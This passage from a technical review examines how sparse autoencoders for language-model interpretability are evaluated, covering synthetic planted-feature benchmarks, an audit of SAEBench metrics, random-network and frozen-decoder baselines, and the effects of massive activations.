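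The argument succeeds against the defence it targets, because non-linear features cannot be the whole explanation for poor results if SAEs also do poorly without them. But it would show that SAEs will fail on real models only if the artificial data were easier than real activations in every way that matters, and the data may be harder because their features overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would cause an overlap of 0.15 in a model with about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma 2 2B. With 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would give less than 0.1. The overlap of 0.36 in Korznikov and colleagues' data is therefore probably much higher than in any current language model, unless real networks pack related features unusually close together. Neither group tried to model such packing.

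Curved and multi-dimensional features raise a different objection. No single direction captures the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, but several latents spread around the circle might describe it quite well. An SAE could therefore be useful on a real model without recovering anything like a planted dictionary, which makes failure on artificial data weaker evidence that SAEs are useless on real data. However, this objection gives no reason to think that SAEs would do better on the features that are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to the benchmark but expect them to be hard to score.

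They also admit that the settings are guesses, since nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are related. Some settings clearly affect the results. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, changing only the firing rates reduced TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%. In SynthSAEBench, making feature strengths much more variable gave the original L1 design the best MCC of all, and the benchmark's creators could not explain why.

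A property that nobody thought to vary could matter just as much. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many kinds of network. Almost every latent fired at least sometimes on GPT-2, but 72% never fired on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The cause was a few activation entries with large, nearly constant values, which keep a latent permanently off if its direction points away from them. Subtracting the average activation before training largely solved the problem.

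SynthSAEBench barely tests for this, because its constant offset has a length of only 0.5, while the activations average 28. The omission may not matter much for language models, since Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every one they examined. Still, the effect shows that a simple property of the data can determine whether an SAE works.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main reply is that their benchmark reproduces several results from language models. In both settings, probes beat SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs represent concepts well but reconstruct poorly, and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but represent concepts poorly. The pattern broadly held when they varied the correlations, firing rates and tree depth. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark captures some of the causes of SAE failures, although they chose its configuration partly so that SAEs would train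 on it realistically. The two settings agree on which methods do better, but that gives no reason to expect an F1 near 0.88, or a recovery rate near 7%, on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues cautiously describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

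## SAEBench: scoring features when the true ones are unknown

Researchers don't know the true features of real language models, so they rely on proxy measures, such as how well single latents match labelled concepts. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, collects eight such measures and has become the standard way to compare SAEs. In May 2026, Chanin, one of its co-authors, published an audit of six of the measures and advised researchers to stop using two.

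Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The SAEs covered seven designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka), three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. The activations came from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. They also scored some of the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released, the largest of which have a million latents.

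### Reconstruction, probing and automated descriptions

The main reconstruction measure, loss recovered, compares the language model's prediction loss when it uses its own activations (H), when the SAE's reconstructions replace them (H*), and when zeros replace them (H₀).

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) ÷ (H₀ − H)

If the three losses are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is 9.8 ÷ 10, or 0.98. Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that a reconstruction can noticeably harm the model and still score close to 1.

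Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, SAEBench averages each latent's value over the tokens of each text and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative texts. It then trains a logistic-regression probe on those k latents and reports the probe's accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, where a single latent has to match the concept. A variant called sae-probes, added to SAEBench after publication, uses 113 datasets and tunes each probe by cross-validation.

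For the automated interpretability score described earlier, SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini to label 1,000 randomly chosen latents and tests each label on 14 new passages. Two are among the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two come from the rest of its active range, and ten are random. For a latent that rarely fires, a model that always predicted "not active" would be right on about ten of the 14 passages and score around 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

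### Feature absorption

Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for "snake". Both should fire on the word "snake", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the "snake" latent does. The SAE may therefore add the "starts with S" direction to the "snake" latent and stop the general latent from firing on that word. This is the same absorption as in the earlier "elephant" example. The general latent might fire on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, and its top examples would not show the gaps.

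Karvonen and colleagues adapted a test that Chanin and others had devised in 2024. For each letter, they train a linear probe on the language model's activations and treat its direction as the true direction of "starts with this letter". They then find the SAE's main latents for that letter. These are the best single latent and any further ones that each raise the F1 of a sparse probe by more than 0.03. On words that the full probe classifies correctly, they measure how much the main latents (M) and the other latents (A) contribute along the probe's direction:

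absorption = A ÷ (A + M)

Suppose the activation for "snake" has a component of 10 along the "starts with S" direction. If the main latent supplies 2 of it and the "snake" latent supplies 6, absorption is 6 ÷ (2 + 6), or 0.75. If the main latents supply the whole component, absorption is 0. SAEBench averages absorption over words and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better. With its default settings, any positive contribution from another latent counts as absorption, however small, so part of the measured absorption may come from chance overlap between directions.

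### Measures that remove or edit latents

Four measures test whether changing a few latents affects one concept and leaves others alone.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train it to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender along with profession. They set to zero the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, then test the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

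SCR = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 62% to 74% and an unbiased classifier reaches 92%, SCR is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.40. The benchmark uses eight pairs of classes, four from biographies and four from product reviews.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe for each of five professions, such as accountant and dentist, then zero the latents that matter most for one profession. The score is the drop in that profession's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If removing the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points, the score is 0.18. They repeat this for every profession and for five product categories.

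SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the experimenter removes. SAEBench covers a range of values up to 500 and highlights the results for 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

RAVEL, which Karvonen and colleagues took from earlier research by Huang and others, tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, they copy selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". They use 7,000 examples about cities and Nobel laureates to learn which latents to copy. The "cause" score measures whether the intended fact changed, the "isolation" score measures whether the others stayed the same, and the "disentanglement" score is their average. A supervised method that can also learn its own directions scored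 0.87.

The last measure is unlearning. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia articles. They then force these latents to negative values whenever they fire. They try several settings, keep those that preserve more than 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, and report the lowest accuracy among them on questions about dangerous biology. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one existing test set for this measure to be meaningful.

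### Better reconstruction, mixed results elsewhere

The main finding was that better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on other measures. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. The order changed on other measures. P-annealing SAEs had less absorption than gated ones, although they reconstructed less well. ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents were the best on sparse probing with one latent.

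At the L0 values researchers usually choose, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and Karvonen and colleagues describe them as near the best on sparse probing. Their lead on SCR and absorption was about 30–40%. However, they reconstruct less accurately, which *C²R* (2026) confirms. That paper adds a consistency penalty to several SAE designs and reports a loss of model performance only for the Matryoshka ones.

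Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had higher interpretability scores, but most designs got worse on absorption and SCR as they grew. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and worsened only slightly on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split general concepts into many narrow latents, while the nested training of Matryoshka SAEs preserves the general concepts. Most designs still got worse with size when they varied the number of latents removed, which suggests that the decline isn't just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE.

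Some results differed between measures or models. SAEs with more than 400 active latents, far more than most researchers use, scored better on TPP and RAVEL but not on SCR, even though SCR is closely related to TPP. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model representing concepts such as professions less well. They advise against combining the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

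### Scoring the same SAE again

A measure can distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by more than the measure's random variation. Chanin scored one SAE from Lieberum and colleagues' release five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed, which affects, among other things, which texts and latents are sampled. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores, that standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, and the smallest difference in score between two SAEs that would be reliable.

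| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
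| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column comes from a standard statistical test. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, he used the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95% limit is 2.78. The difference must therefore exceed 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93 × s.

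For SCR with ten latents, s is 0.008, so the threshold is 0.031. If two SAEs score 0.174 and 0.200, the gap of 0.026 is too small to count. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 × s, or 0.018, and the same gap would be reliable. (His text gives multipliers of 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but the formula yields 2.3 and 1.5.)

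The percentages can mislead because they depend on the mean. TPP with 50 latents looks almost four times as noisy as SCR with 500, yet the two need about the same gap. RAVEL's noise is also low partly because its score is an average. Its cause and isolation scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so the standard deviation of their average can be as low as 0.001 only if one score tends to rise when the other falls.

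Three other SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, showed a similar pattern, though the standard deviations differed by up to about a factor of two. Chanin therefore recommends recalculating the threshold for any SAE where the result matters.

### Comparing the scores with planted features

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the artificial data described earlier, and created artificial versions of the sparse probing, SCR and TPP tasks. He then checked whether SAEs that scored well on these tasks had also recovered the planted features well. He could not test automated interpretability and RAVEL this way because they need real text.

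The table gives rank correlations with MCC, the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the planted ones. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the reverse order. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Chanin used rarer features as a control, since scores on them should not track SAE quality.

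| Measure | Latents used | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, common features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, rare features (control) | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.01 / 0.23 / 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.42 / 0.75 / 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

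Sparse probing did well but had two limits. With probes that used 16 latents, most trained SAEs scored above 0.99 accuracy on single common features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the measure can do little to separate good SAEs from better ones. Sparse probing also tracked F1 less well than it tracked MCC, because a probe can set its own threshold for each latent, which hides when a latent fires too often.

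TPP had almost no correlation with MCC when using ten latents. The correlation rose with more latents, but it was even higher for the rare features. So on this data, TPP does not specifically measure how well an SAE represents the features it has room for.

SCR is harder to judge. With ten latents, it tracked MCC about as well as sparse probing did, and the correlation stayed positive up to 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues highlight. With 50 or more, the correlation was negative, so better SAEs tended to score lower. SCR failed most clearly on an artificial SAE that Chanin built to be perfect, with the exact planted directions and feature values. Even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this one.

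He also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on altered versions of the artificial data. Each figure comes from only five SAEs and one seed, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. With five items, swapping the best and the worst lowers a perfect rank correlation from 1 to −0.6.

### Deliberately broken SAEs

Chanin also damaged a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent fired on the same texts as before but pointed in another latent's direction. In the other, he used random weights and set the threshold to keep the usual number of latents active.

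| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the first three measures, because they use only the latents' values. An SAE could therefore score well on them even if its directions were useless for steering a model or tracing a circuit. The scores for random weights also show that the lowest realistic score is well above zero. An interpretability score of 0.694, for example, is close to what a model that always answered "no" would get.

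SCR and RAVEL detected both kinds of damage, so SCR does respond to something real about an SAE. RAVEL's fall is less informative, since SAEBench runs the language model on the edited reconstruction without adding back the original error. A shuffled decoder ruins that reconstruction whether or not the latents were well separated. TPP fell by 0.042, which Chanin says is well outside the noise. But the original SAE's score varied by 0.029 over three runs, and if that figure is a standard deviation, his own test would require a fall of about 0.048.

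### Scores during training

In a third test, Chanin tracked the scores during SAE training on Gemma 2 2B. He first compared four quite different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, over 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all improved. TPP improved when he removed ten or fewer latents but fell for all four SAEs when he removed 50 or more. SCR with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, the trend was a drop of about 0.09 after the first 100 million tokens, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

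Chanin takes these declines as proof that the measures are faulty, since more training should not make an SAE worse. This is probably right, but an SAE could reconstruct better over time while splitting or absorbing more concepts, which SCR and TPP are meant to detect. The low score of the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against SCR, because splitting and absorption cannot explain it. TPP had already given an odd result in the original benchmark, where Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher than SAEs trained on the finished model. They cautioned that the two scores are hard to compare because probes are less accurate on a random model.

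Chanin then trained SAEs that differ from each other as little as those compared in a typical research paper. He trained four Matryoshka variants, which differed only in how many nested groups of latents each training step used, from three random seeds each. He divided the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. A share above 20% for the variants was very unlikely to be due to chance.

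Only seven of 34 scores passed. Three of them (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) are closely related measures of reconstruction. Chanin groups the share of latents that are alive with these three, though it does not strictly measure reconstruction. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. Scores based on the language model's loss, which are the closest to SAEBench's loss recovered, did not pass.

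The training seed often affected scores more than the choice of variant did. It accounted for 71% of the variation in sparse probing with one latent and 45% in SCR with ten. On nine of the scores, a different variant won with each seed, although this would happen 38% of the time if winners were picked at random.

The experiment shows that a small lead from a single training run is weak evidence that one recipe is better than another. The other 27 scores may still be useful. Nobody knows the true differences between the four variants, and if they are almost equally good, a sound measure should not separate them.

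### Which rankings can researchers still trust?

Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement, and avoiding SCR and TPP. Among the scores that go beyond reconstruction, sae-probes has the best support. It had little noise, improved with training, and separated the four different SAEs most clearly. Its ground-truth evidence is less direct because it comes from an artificial version of ordinary sparse probing. RAVEL and automated interpretability have no ground-truth evidence, and automated interpretability separated the four SAEs poorly even though they were very different.

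A gap of about 0.01 on sae-probes or 0.02 on automated interpretability is enough to rule out evaluation noise when choosing between two finished SAEs. To claim that one design is better than another, researchers also need several training runs of each, because the thresholds in the table do not cover variation between runs. Agreement between measures is another rough guide to whether to trust a difference. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for the similar variants.

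The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than before, because two of their leads in the original comparison were on SCR and TPP, but some evidence for them remains. Their lead on RAVEL rests on a measure that passed the tests that could be applied to it. Chanin did not audit absorption, which he regards as a diagnosis of one fault rather than a general measure of quality. The SCR lead also came from removing 20 latents, where the correlation with planted features was still positive, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 in the original SynthSAEBench results. However, Shi and colleagues point out that Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear difference from other designs on board-game models, and that the researcher imposes their nested hierarchy.

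Other conclusions depend more heavily on the doubtful measures. The claim that wider SAEs separate concepts less well now rests mainly on absorption. TPP scores are higher for SAEs with more than 400 active latents, but this may be a quirk of the measure. The original comparison has one protection against noise, because Karvonen and colleagues tested each design at several levels of sparsity, and a lead at most levels is more convincing than a lead at one. Papers reporting small improvements often lack that protection. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025), for instance, judged a change to the training data by five scores, including SCR and TPP with 20 latents.

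Chanin's proposed fixes are to use more datasets, train the internal probes more carefully, and replace the random choice of latents with a reproducible one. The first two distinguish sae-probes from the original sparse probing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) runs a related check on images. It uses pictures with labelled concepts to compare scores for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, and found that one existing score was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new framework aimed at latents that mix several meanings or duplicate one another. SAEBench is still in use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) computes all its SAE scores with it, including scores that depend on setting selected latents to zero.

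## Random baselines: untrained networks and frozen directions

A high score supports a claim only if the score would have been lower had the claim been false. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they remove the thing the score is supposed to measure and compute the score again. For example, a score can't show that an SAE has found what a language model learned if it is just as high for a language model that has learned nothing. The SAEs on untrained chess and Othello networks and Chanin's deliberately broken SAEs were both null tests. Researchers have since run larger tests on language models, randomising either the language model or part of the SAE.

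### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- The "step 0" version has the model's original starting weights, from before any training.
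- The fully randomised version has random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.
- A third version has random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, which keep their trained values.
- The noise control keeps all the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs, so the same word never enters the network in the same form twice.

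They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent based on the passages that activated it most strongly. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these predictions.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as model size increased. Reconstruction scores for the trained and randomised versions were also broadly similar. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

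The interpretability score also didn't reflect some obvious differences between SAEs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only four active latents scored about the same as the standard one, even though it reconstructed the activations much worse. But the score does respond to some failures. When Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on just 1 million tokens, its score fell sharply in later layers.

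Earlier controls found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the larger gap in small Pythia models. The chess SAEs also showed a large gap. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because rare things in text, such as an unusual word, tend to be meaningful in themselves. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare.

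### What survives in a random network

A randomised network still receives the same vector each time a given word occurs, so an SAE can find a latent for the word "trainers" even if the network has learned nothing about trainers. The noise control kept the trained weights but removed this link between words and vectors, and its scores fell to about the level of guessing. Randomising the weights kept the link, and scores stayed high in large models. The scores therefore depended more on which words occurred than on what the network had learned.

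This structure can pass through random weights. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but the strengths z do not, so an SAE could find the same latents in the output. Real networks are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU. Its outputs were almost as easy to reconstruct sparsely when the inputs were Gaussian noise as when they were sums of sparse features. A random network may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

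An early version of these results prompted a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (The salmon comes from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.) One contributor argued that single-word latents explain the similar scores, because "fires on this word" is the easiest kind of description to predict from. All the sampled latents from the random network were single-word latents. The contributor also pointed to a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, and claimed that an SAE on a random network would not find one. Another contributor blamed the evaluation method and predicted that latents from random networks would turn out to be much worse.

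Heap and colleagues provide evidence for this view themselves. To estimate how abstract a latent is, they measured how widely its activity spreads over different tokens. If a share p_t of the latent's activity in its top passages falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

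High entropy alone is not enough, since the noise control had the highest entropy. Its latents fired on many unrelated tokens, and no description fitted them. In the randomised versions of the largest model, descriptions tended to become less accurate as entropy rose. Only the trained version had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, a difference that the average interpretability score did not show.

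Entropy is still a crude measure of abstraction. One latent from the trained model fires mainly on the word "Development" in the names of economic development bodies. It has low entropy but seems to depend on context as well as the word. A latent that responds to several spellings of one word would have higher entropy without being more abstract.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained three baselines on the same data as the ordinary SAEs:

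- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when to use it.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely determines which activations each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. If a training step takes a direction past this limit, the procedure moves it back.

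In the paper's headline comparison, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, measured by the RAVEL disentanglement score. These figures come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines matches the trained SAE on every metric. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

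| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in most of the comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues, although their paper says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two are equal.

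The small differences are still a problem for anyone who treats a high score as proof. Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing tasks, so the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.22 and the frozen decoder beats it by 0.19. An SAE with random directions therefore achieves most of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing.

Causal editing also has a high floor. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about either SAE. The later Gemma layer has the same problem, since trained SAEs score only about 0.51 there.

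The choice of baseline also matters because interpretability and sparse probing measure only the encoder, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is therefore a better null test for these two metrics, and it gave worse results. The probing score was 0.64, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The headline interpretability result thus shows that a latent can be easy to describe even if its decoder direction is nearly random, but not that random encoders produce equally interpretable latents.

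### How random directions can score so well

This is partly because words and topics recur in text, as already described, so even a random latent may respond to related passages.

Selection also helps, because one-latent probing picks the most promising of 73,728 latents for each concept. Suppose the concept corresponds to a single direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with it, but the best of 73,728 would have about 0.09. If the activations varied mainly within 100 dimensions, the similarities would be 0.10 and about 0.4. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary can raise probing scores by itself. Causal editing also selects its latents, but the interpretability scores came from 200 latents chosen at random, so selection can't explain those scores.

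The frozen decoder's directions also carried some information about the activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they pointed more often in the directions along which activations vary. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43, but the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

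The soft-frozen decoder has much more freedom than a limit of 0.8 might suggest. A direction at the limit has the form

d = 0.8d₀ + 0.6u

where d₀ is its random start and u can be any direction at right angles to d₀. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that its starting direction had nothing to do with. This is almost 30 times the typical similarity between random directions in this space.

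Several latents together can match a feature more closely than any one of them can alone. Suppose ten latents have starting directions at right angles to one another and to a feature f, and each is rotated towards f as far as the limit allows. If all ten fire with strength 1, their components along f add up to 6. Their components along the starting directions have a combined length of only 0.8 × √10, or about 2.5, because those directions are at right angles. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with f, compared with 0.6 for each latent.

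Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given feature lies within the limit of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match between a single latent and the feature, but a group of latents could still represent the feature well. They also tested stricter limits. The last row below uses uniformly random directions, to match the soft-frozen SAEs.

| Lowest similarity to the start | Largest sideways component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
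|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores barely change between 0.80 and 0.95, which weakens the objection that 0.8 is too generous. But the editing score drops from 0.68 to 0.56 when the directions can't move at all. Small, coordinated movements seem to matter for editing, so the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.73 is not the score of a random dictionary. The probing score shows no such drop, as expected, because it does not depend on the directions.

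Ordinary SAEs also achieve most of their reconstruction quality with only small changes to their directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training. They suspect that the encoder mainly learns to choose well from a large, nearly random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

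### Weak scores and weak methods

If a trained SAE and a random baseline get similar scores, the method may be weak, or the score may just be a poor measure of it. Researchers can't determine which from this comparison alone, so they need other evidence.

For the untrained networks, most of that evidence suggests that the average interpretability score is a weak measure. Token entropy showed a difference between trained and untrained networks that this score missed, and exact labels showed a large one in chess. Heap and colleagues explicitly state that they don't claim SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

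A metric can still be useful for comparing SAEs when frozen baselines score well on it, because scores can still rise with SAE quality. Chanin, whose audit supported sparse probing, describes that audit as complementary to the frozen baselines. A probing accuracy of 0.70 is then weak evidence of quality by itself, but a reliable lead over another SAE may still indicate a better one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each metric.

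The evidence against the method comes mainly from systems with a known answer, such as the planted dictionaries that most SAE designs failed to recover. The frozen baselines add an indirect reason for concern. Keeping the directions close to their random starting points raised the unexplained variance from 15% to 21%, so letting training move them further improves reconstruction. But better reconstruction does not show that the directions match the language model's own features.

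A defender of SAEs might reply that groups of latents represent concepts even if single latents don't. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label and edit latents one at a time. They add that with five latents per probe, the best baseline was still only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. On the main Gemma layer, however, the BatchTopK SAE's lead grew from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which gives the reply a little support.

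### Massive activations

A dominant direction in the activations can also produce good scores for trivial reasons. Many transformers produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The outliers that Simon and colleagues linked to dead latents are a related problem.

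If an SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, its explained variance reveals little about everything else. Let w be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total ÷ (1 − w)

In GPT-2, w is 0.97, so an SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves about 0.004 ÷ 0.03, or 13%, of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan found that 99.96% of the total variance was explained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction was not.

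The same direction distorts judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then checked whether SAEs trained from other random seeds had a matching latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match. A random choice of 50 latents would have left 19 to 27 unmatched.

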